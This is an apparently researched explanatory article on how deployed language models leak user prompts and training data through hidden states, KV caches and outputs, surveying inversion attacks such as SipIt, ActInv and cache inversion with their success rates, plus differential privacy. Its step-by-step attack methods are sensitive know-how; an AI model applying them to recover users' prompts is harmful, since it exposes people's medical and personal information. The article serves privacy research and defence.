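# How neural networks in use leak user inputs and training data through hidden states and outputs, and what reduces it

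## What a deployed network exposes, and to whom

A neural network leaks information when someone can work backwards from the numbers it produces to the data that went into it. The network turns an input into an output through many steps of arithmetic, using stored numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. The intermediate results depend on the user's input and the weights depend on the training data, so both can reveal information that people expected to stay private. Researchers study what an outsider can recover, which numbers and what access they need to do it, and what drawbacks prevention has. Much recent work concerns large language models, the text-producing networks behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, because people type confidential medical, legal and commercial information into them. Networks that classify images or recognise faces leak in related ways.

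A deployed network can leak what users have just typed through the values it computes for each request. That risk ends once every copy of those values is gone. The network can also leak training data through its weights, which exposes people whose writing, records or photographs were used to train it. These people may never have used the service, and deleting a conversation does not protect them. Their risk lasts as long as any copy of the model exists. Some people face both risks, for instance when a company trains its next model on its users' conversations.

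### From question to answer

Suppose a patient types "Can I take ibuprofen with lithium for my back pain". Lithium is mainly used to treat bipolar disorder, so someone reading the question could guess at a diagnosis the patient never mentioned. The text usually reaches the model provider over an encrypted connection, and the provider's server then decrypts it.

The server first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta used in many experiments, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Real software might split "ibuprofen" into several tokens, but to keep the example simple, we count each word as one, for ten in all. Anyone with the vocabulary can turn the numbers back into text, so the numbering does not hide the input.

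The model then looks up each of the ten tokens in a table that has one row per vocabulary entry, and copies out that token's row. In Llama-3-8B, each row is a vector of 4,096 numbers called a token embedding. Someone who has the table can undo this step too, by finding the row that matches each vector.

The ten vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings information from earlier positions into each position's vector, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector separately. In outline, layer j computes h_j = FFN_j(MHA_j(h_{j−1})), where MHA is the attention step, FFN is the feed-forward step, and h_0 is the token embeddings. The vector that a layer produces for one token position is called a hidden state. After a few layers, the hidden state at "pain" can also carry information about "lithium".

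Every layer's hidden states have ample room for the whole question, so there is little reason to expect the processing to scramble it beyond recovery. Specifying ten tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 170 bits. A single layer's hidden states for those tokens contain 40,960 numbers, or about 655,000 bits at the common precision of 16 bits each. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) builds on a proof that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states.

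Normally, hidden states exist only briefly, in the memory of the provider's graphics processors. In split inference, they also travel over a network. The user's phone runs the first few layers (five in most of Fan and Wang's tests) and sends the resulting hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. This is supposed to protect privacy because the phone never sends the words themselves.

The server also keeps data from the attention computation in a store called the KV cache. At each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To decide how much position i should draw on an earlier position j, it multiplies the query of i by the key of j and converts the results into weights that add up to one. It then sums the values using those weights. Later tokens do not change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the server stores them instead of recomputing them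 for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text and often reaches gigabytes. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that production systems almost always store it and move it between machines without encryption, because encrypting so much data would slow the service too much.

Providers may keep the cache after answering, in case a later request opens with the same text, as each new turn of a conversation does. Microsoft typically clears such caches on its Azure service after 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity, and always within an hour of the last use. An extended option keeps them for up to 24 hours and moves keys and values to storage beside the graphics processor when memory is full. The server calculates these keys and values from the prompt's tokens, and Luo and colleagues reconstructed prompts from them. OpenAI's statement that its prompt cache holds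 keys and values, "not the tokens themselves", is therefore little assurance that prompts stay secret.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each of the 128,000 vocabulary entries. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j, where z_i is the logit of token i. The server picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text.

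The model's answer can reveal the user's question. Anyone who reads a warning that ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood can guess what the user asked. This limits the privacy that split inference could provide, even if the hidden states were perfectly protected. In Fan and Wang's version of the protocol, the server chooses the output tokens, so it has the reply in plain text. An answer can also contain passages that the model memorized in training, which expose someone other than the user.

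A service that looks up reference documents also computes an embedding, a single vector for the whole question, and compares it with stored vectors for the documents. Databases of these vectors can remain after a conversation ends.

### The observers

What someone can recover depends on which of these values they have and whether they also have the weights. Having the weights is called white-box access, and having only what the model returns is called black-box access.

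| Observer | What they can see | Access to the model | People mainly at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Prompt, all internal values, answer | White-box | Users and people in the training data |
| Operator of the machines, where protected hardware runs the model | KV cache kept outside the protected area | Often white-box | Users |
| Server in split inference | Hidden states from the user's device; usually the answer | Usually white-box | Users |
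| Auditor or safety monitor | Hidden states from chosen layers | White-box or black-box | Users |
| Another customer on the same machine | Response times that depend on shared caches | Black-box | Other users |
| API customer (a developer or company that sends requests to the model) | Generated text, sometimes probabilities | Black-box | People in the training data; authors of hidden instructions |
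| Someone near the device or on its network | Size and timing of traffic, physical emissions | Often none | Users |
| Holder of open weights | The weights, and every value computed on inputs of their choice | White-box | People in the training data |

A provider can read users' questions without any attack, because they arrive on its servers as readable text. Protecting users from the provider means changing what it receives or where the computation runs. One option is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. But Luo and colleagues point out that designers place the large KV cache outside this area to keep the service fast, so the operator can read the cache without breaking into anything. They assume an attacker who has the cache and the model's weights but cannot observe the values passing through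 the processor.

For split inference, Fan and Wang assume an "honest but curious" server, which follows the agreed procedure but tries to work out the prompt. They also assume it has the weights of the layers on the user's phone, which seems fair because the company running the server will usually have supplied those layers.

An auditor can invert hidden states without having the network's weights. (Inversion is the recovery of an input from something the network computed from it.) In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) consider an outside firm that has permission to inspect hidden states for safety, but secretly keeps a copy and inverts it later. The firm can submit its own texts, record the hidden states that come back, and use those pairs to train a second model that translates hidden states into text.

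*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has deployed probes, small classifiers that take hidden states as input, in versions of Gemini that the public uses. These probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each token's hidden state by a learned vector, averages the results over the prompt and flags the prompt if the average passes a threshold. Running the probes takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed for another language model to check each prompt, because the monitored model has already computed the hidden states.

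A probe of this sort outputs a single number per prompt, which reveals little. The main exposure comes from the hidden states that engineers collect to build it. Kramár and colleagues' harmless examples include real user traffic with personal information already removed. It is right to remove this information before computing the hidden states, because states computed from the full text could carry the same details in a form that no one can check by eye.

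Other monitors output much more than a number. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe a hidden state in words and another copy to rebuild the hidden state from the description. A closer match between the rebuilt and original states means the description captured more information. Some descriptions named a user's gender or occupation, which the model had inferred from context. Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, calls it increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly, because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. If that continues, more systems and people will have reason to handle hidden states.

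A customer who shares a machine with the patient can guess a prompt and time the response. An unusually fast response is a sign that the prompt is already in the cache. Microsoft does not share prompt caches between Azure subscriptions, which prevents one subscriber from testing another's prompts this way. API customers see only their own answers, so the secrets they can extract are mostly training data stored in the weights or instructions that a developer placed before the conversation. Someone who has downloaded a model can look for the same training data with no limit on attempts and no monitoring by a provider.

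### Measuring a reconstruction

Suppose an attacker recovers the patient's question as "Can I take aspirin with lithium for my pain". Eight of these nine tokens are correct, one is wrong, and one token from the original question is missing.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Is the whole text identical? | 0 |
| Token precision | Correct tokens ÷ tokens in the reconstruction = 8/9 | 0.89 |
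| Token recall | Correct tokens ÷ tokens in the original = 8/10 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.84 |
| ROUGE-L | As F1, but counting only the longest run of tokens in the same order, gaps allowed | 0.84 |

Across a test set, exact match is the percentage of prompts that the attacker recovered perfectly. ROUGE-L differs from F1 only when the tokens are in the wrong order. If the attacker had recovered the same nine tokens in alphabetical order, ROUGE-L would drop to 0.53, but precision, recall and F1 would not change because they count matches regardless of order.

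A separate model computes an embedding vector for each of the two texts, and semantic similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The score approaches 1 as the vectors' directions converge. Replacing "ibuprofen" with "aspirin" would probably lower the score only slightly, since both are common painkillers. The score depends on the embedding model, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

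The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about which layer is safer. Dong and colleagues ran one of their attacks on short prompts to Llama-2, a 32-layer model. From the second layer, they recovered 52.61% of the prompts exactly, with an average semantic similarity of 94.24 out of 100. From the eighth layer, they recovered only 6.05% exactly, but similarity rose slightly to 95.74. The eighth layer therefore looks far safer when judged by exact matches, but no safer when judged by similarity. Much of the gap comes from stray errors, such as the date "2/2/2017" being recovered as "två017" in one prompt.

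Whether such an error matters depends on the secret. Luo and colleagues aim for word-for-word recovery, which they call the most severe breach because it yields exact credentials, personal identifiers and proprietary logic. A password with one wrong character won't log an attacker in, though it makes the correct one easier to guess. The patient's diagnosis can leak even when most of the words are wrong. "Is it safe to use a painkiller while on lithium" shares only one word with the original and has an F1 of 0.10, but it reveals the likely diagnosis just as well. A defence that garbles tokens can therefore protect a password but still leave a patient's diagnosis exposed.

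Fluent reconstructed text is also weak evidence of a leak. An inversion model trained on medical conversations will write a plausible medical question even from a vector that contains almost no information about the input, so researchers need to compare its similarity score with the score the same model gets without the vector. For training data, a long verbatim passage is strong evidence that the model memorized that text, whereas a paraphrase may come from general knowledge. Membership inference tries only to determine whether a given record was in the training data, without reconstructing text, and researchers score it by its true and false positive rates.

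### Differential privacy

Each of these scores measures how well one attack did, and a later attack may do better. Differential privacy instead provides a mathematical limit that holds against every attack, including those not yet invented.

Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as a training algorithm that adds noise and releases a model's weights. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

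Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In words, adding, removing or changing one record can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small extra probability δ. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so whoever sees the result learns very little about whether the record was there. The factor is about 2.7 with ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 with ε = 8. At ε = 8 the bound alone guarantees little, even if known attacks fail.

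The δ term has to be tiny. A procedure that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise releases nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Yet with a million records and δ at one in a million, it would expose one person on average.

How much the guarantee protects a person depends on what counts as one record, which in training may be a single document or everything one person contributed. If a patient wrote 40 posts and the guarantee covers each post at ε = 0.5, the limit for all 40 together is ε = 20, which means including them could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 485 million.

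For a user's prompt, M is the step that adds noise before anything leaves the phone, and D and D′ are two prompts the user might have typed. The record can be the whole prompt or one token of it. If ε = 1 per token and δ is ignored, changing "lithium" to "insulin" in the patient's question can shift the chance of any transmitted result by a factor of at most about 2.7. Changing all ten words, for example to a question about gardening, can shift it by a factor of up to about 22,000.

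## Recovering prompts from a language model's hidden states

A layer's hidden states can hold far more information than a prompt contains, but the network could still discard part of the prompt. Some steps of a transformer, the design nearly all current language models use, do lose information on their own. Normalization rescales each vector to a standard size, so a vector and its double come out almost identical. Attention combines many vectors into one weighted average. If two prompts produced the same hidden states, no attacker could tell which one the user had typed.

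Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Their theorem concerns r(s; θ), the final layer's hidden state at the last token of a prompt s, in a model with weights θ. Suppose the developer sets the initial weights at random from a continuous distribution. The developer then trains the model with any finite number of steps of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the model's errors. Then, with probability one,

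s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for every pair of prompts that fit in the model's context window. A function with this property is injective. The complete set of hidden states at any earlier layer must also differ between prompts, because the model computes the last state from them.

### Why collisions are so rare

A toy model shows the idea behind the proof. Its vocabulary has three tokens, each with a number for an embedding: "stop" is 1, "taking" is 2 and "lithium" is 4. The hidden state at each position is the token's own number plus w times the hidden state at the previous position, where w is the model's only weight. The prompt "lithium stop" ends in the state 1 + 4w, and "taking taking" ends in 2 + 2w. These are equal only if w is 0.5, and a w picked at random from all the numbers between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being 0.5. Other pairs of prompts may end in equal states at other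 values of w, but the number of such values is finite, so the probability of picking any of them is still zero.

The proof treats the squared distance between the last states of two prompts, s and s′, as a function of the model's billions of weights, θ: h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖². Every operation in the model is real-analytic, which means that a power series reproduces it exactly around any point, so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

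One choice of weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that pass that token's embedding straight through. If they differ earlier, one attention calculation can draw almost entirely on the first position where they differ and copy that token's information to the end.

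Training does not pick weights at random, but the probability of a collision still stays at zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L measures the model's error and η is the step size. This map is also real-analytic and is locally reversible almost everywhere, so it can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it onto one of these thin sets, which have zero volume.

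The proof assumes smooth activation functions. It does not cover collisions that someone creates deliberately, for instance by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding. It also does not cover quantization, which rounds weights to a small set of values to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues state the theorem for plain gradient descent, but developers usually train large models with more complex update rules.

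The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. One hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can take at most 2^65,536 values. There are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a last hidden state. Nearly all of those prompts are random strings that nobody would type, so only experiments can settle whether realistic prompts ever share one.

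Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages and code through models from several families, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama. They compared the last hidden states of all pairs, about 5 billion, and counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They found none at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits had no collisions either, and their closest pairs were further apart than at full precision.

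A harsher test took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every vocabulary token to the end of each in turn, and compared the resulting states. For Gemma3-1B, this made about 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. But the first test compared unrelated documents, which rarely differ by a single word, and the harsher test varied only the last token. Neither directly shows whether changing one digit near the start of a long document leaves a clear trace in the last state.

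A prompt can be hard to recover from its hidden state even if no other prompt produces that state. The product of two large primes, for example, comes from no other pair of primes, but finding the primes from the product is so hard that much of the internet's encryption relies on that difficulty. Nikolaou and colleagues left open how to recover a prompt efficiently from its last hidden state alone. The attacks that have recovered prompts exactly use the hidden states at every position, which a server receives in split inference.

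### Guessing one token at a time

Language models that generate text from left to right use causal attention, so the hidden state at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. An attacker can therefore identify the first token before considering the second.

Suppose the toy model has w = 0.3 and a user types "stop taking lithium". The attacker sees the hidden states 1, 2.3 and 4.69. For each position, the attacker computes the state that each of the three tokens would produce after the tokens already recovered:

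| Position | Observed state | With "stop" | With "taking" | With "lithium" | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | stop |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 | taking |
| 3 | 4.69 | 1.69 | 2.69 | 4.69 | lithium |

This takes at most nine trials, compared with 27 for testing every three-token prompt. The saving grows with vocabulary size and prompt length. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^51 ten-token prompts, but the attacker needs at most 1.28 million trials.

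Thomas, Zahran and colleagues used this search as the first step of an attack on systems that shuffle hidden states (*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, 2025). The attacker's computed states rarely match the observed ones exactly, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on the order. Thomas and colleagues therefore accepted a token if its state was within a small distance of the observed one, and took the token with the nearest state if none was.

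Usually only the correct token falls within a tolerance like this, because its state is much closer to the observed state than any other token's. If several tokens regularly passed, the attack would fail, since two matches at each of 50 positions would leave about 10^15 possible prompts.

Testing the whole vocabulary is slow, so Thomas and colleagues let a language model predict the next token and tested its most likely predictions first. This reduced the average search to about 100 tokens per position and the time to recover a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes. A random password would take longer, because a language model ranks the password's tokens low, but a full search should still find it.

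They tested the attack on 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens, using six layers from the 1st to the 26th. It recovered every text perfectly from Gemma-2-2B at all six layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered all of them up to layer 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. The shortcut caused most of the errors. Before an unexpected line break or an accidentally repeated word, the language model sometimes proposed a wrong token that was just close enough to pass, and the attack accepted it without testing the right one.

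SipIt, the attack that Nikolaou and colleagues built on their theorem, uses gradients to choose which tokens to test. It runs the model with a trial vector in place of the unknown token's embedding, then computes the gradient, which shows how to change the vector to bring the resulting hidden state closer to the observed one. After each adjustment, SipIt tests the nearest untried token, and it stops when one matches. Under the theorem's assumptions, it finds the whole prompt within the same maximum number of trials as a full search. It also works when a hidden state is noisy, as long as the error is less than half the distance between the hidden states of the two closest candidates.

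SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, including ten made of random tokens. It took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tested tokens in random order. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaging 112 seconds per prompt on Mistral and 549 on Llama. To recover each token, it tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary, or roughly 270 tokens for Llama. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that hidden states are "the prompt in disguise" and deserve the same protection as the text.

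### Which tokens fail, and how an attacker can tell

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, changed this procedure to study its errors. Their version lets the trial vector settle completely before testing the tokens nearest to it. On ten-token web texts and the last layer of GPT-2 Small, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly when it could test up to 2,000 nearby tokens, and 97.5% with up to 10,000 tokens and twice as many adjustment steps. In most failures, therefore, the right token was somewhat further down the list. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SipIt's published code recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the most accurate version of the new method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

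The tokens it most often got wrong were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of common function words lie close together, so a tiny error in the trial vector can land on a neighbour, while names, technical terms and digits have more space around them. If so, the words an attacker cares about most would be the easiest to recover. But function words also make up much of any English text, so a count of errors does not show how likely each occurrence is to fail.

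More importantly, they found that an attacker can detect errors without the original prompt. After choosing a token, the attacker runs it through the model and measures the remaining mismatch with the observed hidden state. When every token is right, the total mismatch over the prompt is around 10^−11. A wrong token makes the mismatch jump, and it keeps growing because the attacker computes every later state from a prefix that contains the error. By the tenth token, the totals for correct and incorrect reconstructions differ by a factor of about ten billion.

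Dong and colleagues had pointed out that real attackers may be unable to check their results because they lack the original text. Anyone with the weights can use the mismatch to check them. The mismatch should also help an attacker who does not know which layer the hidden states came from, since they could try each layer and see which produces a near-perfect match.

### Solving for all tokens at once

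Token-by-token attacks slow down as the prompt grows, because the attacker has to process a longer prefix for each new guess. ActInv, the attack that Fan and Wang used against split inference, searches for the whole prompt at once. It starts with one trial vector per position, runs the vectors through the same layers that the user's device runs, and compares the result with the hidden states that the server received. It then adjusts all the vectors together to reduce the difference, up to 2,000 times. After the last adjustment, it replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding.

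Fan and Wang tested ActInv on ten models with 0.6 billion to 30 billion weights. One test set contained 7,321 messages from patients to doctors, averaging 112 tokens each. For the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, 99.8% of the tokens in ActInv's reconstructions were correct, and they covered 99.3% of the original tokens. The results were weakest for Falcon3-1B, where the same two figures were 96.8% and 92.1%.

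They estimate that computation grows with the square of the prompt's length for ActInv and with the cube for SipIt. They assume that SipIt reprocesses all the earlier tokens for each new one. Thomas and colleagues reduced that repetition in their own attack by storing results for the tokens already recovered.

Fan and Wang also argue that the injectivity theorem supports ActInv, because if the trial vectors reproduce the observed hidden states, the prompt must be right. But the theorem compares only prompts made of real tokens. ActInv's trial vectors can take any value, and some that match no token might produce almost the same hidden states. Słowikowski and Majewski saw something like this when their trial vector reached a very close match but its nearest token was wrong. ActInv's high accuracy on real prompts is therefore better evidence for it than the theorem is. An attacker can still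 confirm the recovered tokens by running them through the model.

### Deeper layers

Dong and colleagues used a similar method, called Embedding Recovery, and found that it failed in deeper layers. To compute how a trial vector should change, the attacker works backwards through the layers and multiplies their effects. The products can become huge. They reached about 10^12 by the eighth layer of Llama-2, which led the search towards poor solutions.

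The second method, Token Basis Selection, builds each trial vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions and adjusts the weights. It limits the size of the weights to keep the adjustments stable. For Llama-3, it needs about 4,000 weights per token, compared with more than 120,000 for an older method that gave every vocabulary entry its own adjustable score. The older method recovered no correct tokens from Llama-2's second layer.

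The table compares the two methods on short prompts to the 32-layer Llama-2. F1 ranges from 0 to 100, and the score for Embedding Recovery at layer 16 comes from a separate sample of 200 prompts.

| Layer | Embedding Recovery: exact matches | Embedding Recovery: F1 | Token Basis Selection: exact matches | Token Basis Selection: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 | – | – |
| 8 | 6.1% | 87.9 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
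| 16 | – | 7.6 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | – | – | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | – | – | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Deeper layers might contain less of the prompt, which would explain these figures. Fan and Wang saw a similar decline when they moved more layers onto the user's device. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, the share of correct tokens in ActInv's reconstructions fell from 99.8% with two layers on the device to 77.7% with seven. But they had also set half of the transmitted numbers to zero as a defence, which removes information directly. Fan and Wang suggest that each layer discards some information and also makes the optimization harder.

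The token-by-token results favour the second explanation. Thomas and colleagues' attack was almost perfect at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, and SipIt took only slightly longer at GPT-2's last layer than at its first. Thomas and colleagues' attack only runs the model forwards, so unstable gradients cannot affect it. SipIt uses gradients only to choose which tokens to test first, and it confirms each token by running the model forwards. Running more layers on the user's phone therefore offers little protection against a server that has those layers' weights.

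The optimization settings also matter. Dong and colleagues obtained far better results from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with smaller adjustments and a different measure of distance. On the 25 longest prompts from a set of mental-health questions, Token Basis Selection reached an F1 of 97.9 out of 100. The reconstruction of a 4,112-token medical prompt had an F1 of 86.9 and a semantic similarity of 95.2. None of these long reconstructions was exact. Some errors were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", and others were stray fragments of code or foreign words.

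Larger models were no safer. With the same settings on mental-health questions, F1 was 88.3 for a 70-billion-weight Llama and 78.5 for the 8-billion-weight one, although attacking the larger model took seven times as long and ten times as much memory. Dong and colleagues suspect that the larger model's wider hidden states retain more information. Differences between model families may matter more. The attack recovered 64% of long programming prompts exactly from Qwen2.5-Coder, which is specialised for programming, but only 12.9% from the general version of Qwen2.5. Both Qwen models were easier to invert than Llama-3. Dong and colleagues suspect that an extra set of weights in Qwen's attention step is responsible, but they did not train a model to test this.

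Fan and Wang compared five attacks on Qwen3-8B, using hidden states from the fifth layer. Besides the methods above, they included an attack by Qu and colleagues, which uses a second language model to help turn the trial vectors into words, and a classifier from *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025). Each attack's score is the average of its token precision and recall.

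| Attack | Prompts | Score | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (Luo, Yu and Xiao) | Full length | 43.1 | 0.22 min, excluding training |
| Token Basis Selection (Dong and colleagues) | Full length | 88.3 | 7.43 min |
| Qu and colleagues' attack | Full length | 98.5 | 9.59 min |
| ActInv (Fan and Wang) | Full length | 99.5 | 7.20 min |
| SipIt (Nikolaou and colleagues) | First tenth only | 99.7 | 4.92 min |
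| ActInv (Fan and Wang) | First tenth only | 99.7 | 0.78 min |

Fan and Wang compared SipIt with ActInv on shortened prompts because SipIt was so slow. The shortened prompts had only about four tokens, compared with an average of about 36 in the full prompts. At that length the two attacks were equally accurate, and ActInv was six times faster. The table does not show how accurate SipIt would be on long prompts, and Fan and Wang did not include Thomas and colleagues' faster search.

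### Attacks without the weights

All of these attacks except the classifier need the weights of every layer up to the one where the hidden states were captured. An auditor who sees only hidden states has to learn from examples how those states correspond to text.

Luo, Yu and Xiao noticed that a hidden state depends mostly on the token at its own position. They ran "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and the same sentence with "cat" in place of "dog" through GPT-2 and Llama-3.2. After the first layer, the states differed greatly at the changed word and only slightly at the words that followed. Across many texts, all the states for "which" formed one cluster and all the states for "the" formed another. An attacker can therefore train a classifier to predict a token from its hidden state alone. Because the classifier handles each position separately, an early mistake does not affect later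 tokens. The classifier also does not need causal attention, and they used it on BERT, where each position draws on the words both before and after it.

About 200 examples of each token, collected by submitting texts to the model, were enough for accuracy above 90%. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is at least 26 million examples. The examples have to include the words the victim uses. A classifier trained on Wikipedia was 98% accurate on other Wikipedia text at layer 32 of GPT-2 but only 61% accurate on a set of questions and answers, because about a quarter of the tokens in that set were missing from its training data. Luo, Yu and Xiao raised the accuracy above 90% by creating random token sequences that ended in the missing tokens. The much lower score in Fan and Wang's table may therefore be partly due to how they trained the classifier.

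An attacker with few queries does worse. When the attacker had only one example of each token, choosing the token with the nearest example was 77% accurate at layer 2 of GPT-2, 45% at layer 10 and 11% at layer 30. Depth protects against this attacker because the clusters spread out and overlap in later layers. Luo, Yu and Xiao improved the results by keeping only the confident guesses, training a classifier on them and using a language model to fill in the remaining tokens. In most of their tests, this recovered more than half of the tokens.

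Dong and colleagues considered an auditor who suspects the hidden model is an adapted version of a public one. Adapting a model usually changes its weights only slightly, so its hidden states stay close to the original's. Small networks trained on the hidden states of known models identified the original almost perfectly. The auditor can then adjust a copy of the public model to imitate the hidden one and run Token Basis Selection on the copy. This worked poorly. On mental-health questions, the best F1 was 43.4 for a medical version of Llama-3 and 30.8 for Llama-3.1, compared with 97.9 when the attacker had the weights. Small differences between the copy and the real model led the attack to wrong tokens.

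Dong and colleagues got better results by treating the problem as translation. They trained T5, a model often used for translation, to turn hidden states from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B into text. On short instructions similar to its training data, T5 recovered 61.4% of prompts exactly, with an F1 of 96.9. After training on about 9,500 general examples, it reached an F1 of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. It also reached an F1 of 78.6 on mental-health questions using hidden states from a related model, Llama-3, without further training.

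On programming questions, which were rare in its training data, the same approach produced no meaningful text. Its mistakes are also harder to notice than those of optimization attacks, which leave visibly garbled text where they fail. The translator writes fluent text that may omit whole sentences, and someone without the model's weights cannot check the result by running it through the model.

### When only one hidden state leaks

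The attacks so far use hidden states from every position. If only the last token's state leaks, the attacker cannot confirm the prompt one token at a time and must search over whole prompts.

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained an inverter for this case. A small network turns the single hidden state into several vectors in the form of token embeddings. A language model takes these vectors as input and generates an estimate of the original text. They trained only the small network, using 640,000 Wikipedia passages. The language model can come from a different family than the model under attack.

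For 16-token passages, the method recovered roughly half of the words, with an average single-word F1 of 0.64 from Gemma-7B's hidden states and 0.46 from Llama-3.2-3B's. When Zhao and colleagues trained on mismatched pairs of hidden states and texts, the scores fell sharply, so the language model was not just generating plausible Wikipedia sentences. For Llama-3.1-8B, the middle layers, around 10 to 15, worked best.

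Longer texts were harder to recover. F1 for Llama-3.1-8B's states fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64. For Llama-3.2-3B it was 0.30 at both 128 and 256 tokens, and common words such as "the" probably account for part of that score. The general topic was easier to recover, scoring at least 0.68 out of 1 even for the longest texts. Zhao and colleagues describe the last state as an information bottleneck, but the decline may depend more on what their inverter can decode than on what the state contains. The state has room for 65,536 bits, and 64 tokens take up only about 1,100.

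The experiments also included short clinical summaries with patients' names, ages and symptoms. These summaries were not in the inverter's training data. On Mistral-7B's hidden states, token F1 was 0.26, compared with 0.42 for Wikipedia text of similar length. The reconstructions often kept the medical subject but sometimes invented specific facts, such as an implausible body-mass index. An attacker who obtained the last hidden state of a patient's question might learn that it was about medication but could not trust the drug name in the reconstruction.

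## Leaks from the serving system: stored caches, network traffic and physical emissions

A server may keep a KV cache for minutes or hours, and anyone who copies it can try to reconstruct the prompt. People without access to the cache can still learn about the prompt through side channels, which are side effects of the computation such as the delay before a reply starts, the size of its encrypted packets, or the processor's electromagnetic emissions.

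### Reading a stored cache

Operators leave caches unencrypted mainly for speed. Luo and colleagues found that computing one gigabyte of Llama-3.1-8B's cache from a prompt took 3.4 seconds, and encrypting it with AES, the standard cipher, took another 3.0. Their test program was not optimized, though. Processors with built-in AES instructions can encrypt several gigabytes per second, so a well-engineered system might lose much less time.

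The simplest attack on an unencrypted cache reverses the multiplication that produced it. In each layer, the attention step takes a vector x for each token and computes the value vector v = xW, where W is a matrix of weights. If W has an inverse, an attacker with the weights can compute x = vW⁻¹. The same method works for keys once the attacker undoes the rotation that encodes the token's position.

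Only a square matrix can have an inverse. Suppose x consists of two numbers, a and b, and the cache stores a + b = 5 and a − b = 1. Then a must be 3 and b must be 2. If the cache stores only a + b = 5, there are infinitely many solutions. Older models such as Llama-7B have square matrices, but most newer ones store shorter keys and values to save memory. Llama-3.1-8B turns the 4,096 numbers in x into 1,024 for the key and 1,024 for the value.

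Even with a square matrix, the attack gives readable text only at the first layer, where x is a rescaled token embedding that the attacker can look up. In later layers, x is a hidden state, so looking it up in the embedding table gives nonsense. An attacker could still run a token-by-token search on the recovered hidden states instead.

Llama-3.2-1B was an exception. Luo and colleagues recovered its prompts almost perfectly from the first layer, although its matrices are not square. They attribute this success to the high rank of the matrices relative to the size of the hidden state. That explanation seems incomplete, because the model shortens its vectors by the same factor of four as Llama-3.1-8B, where the attack failed.

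Candidate matching works in more cases because it doesn't need to invert the matrix, so the matrix's shape doesn't matter. It applies the token-by-token search to keys and values instead of hidden states, and the cache from any single layer is enough.

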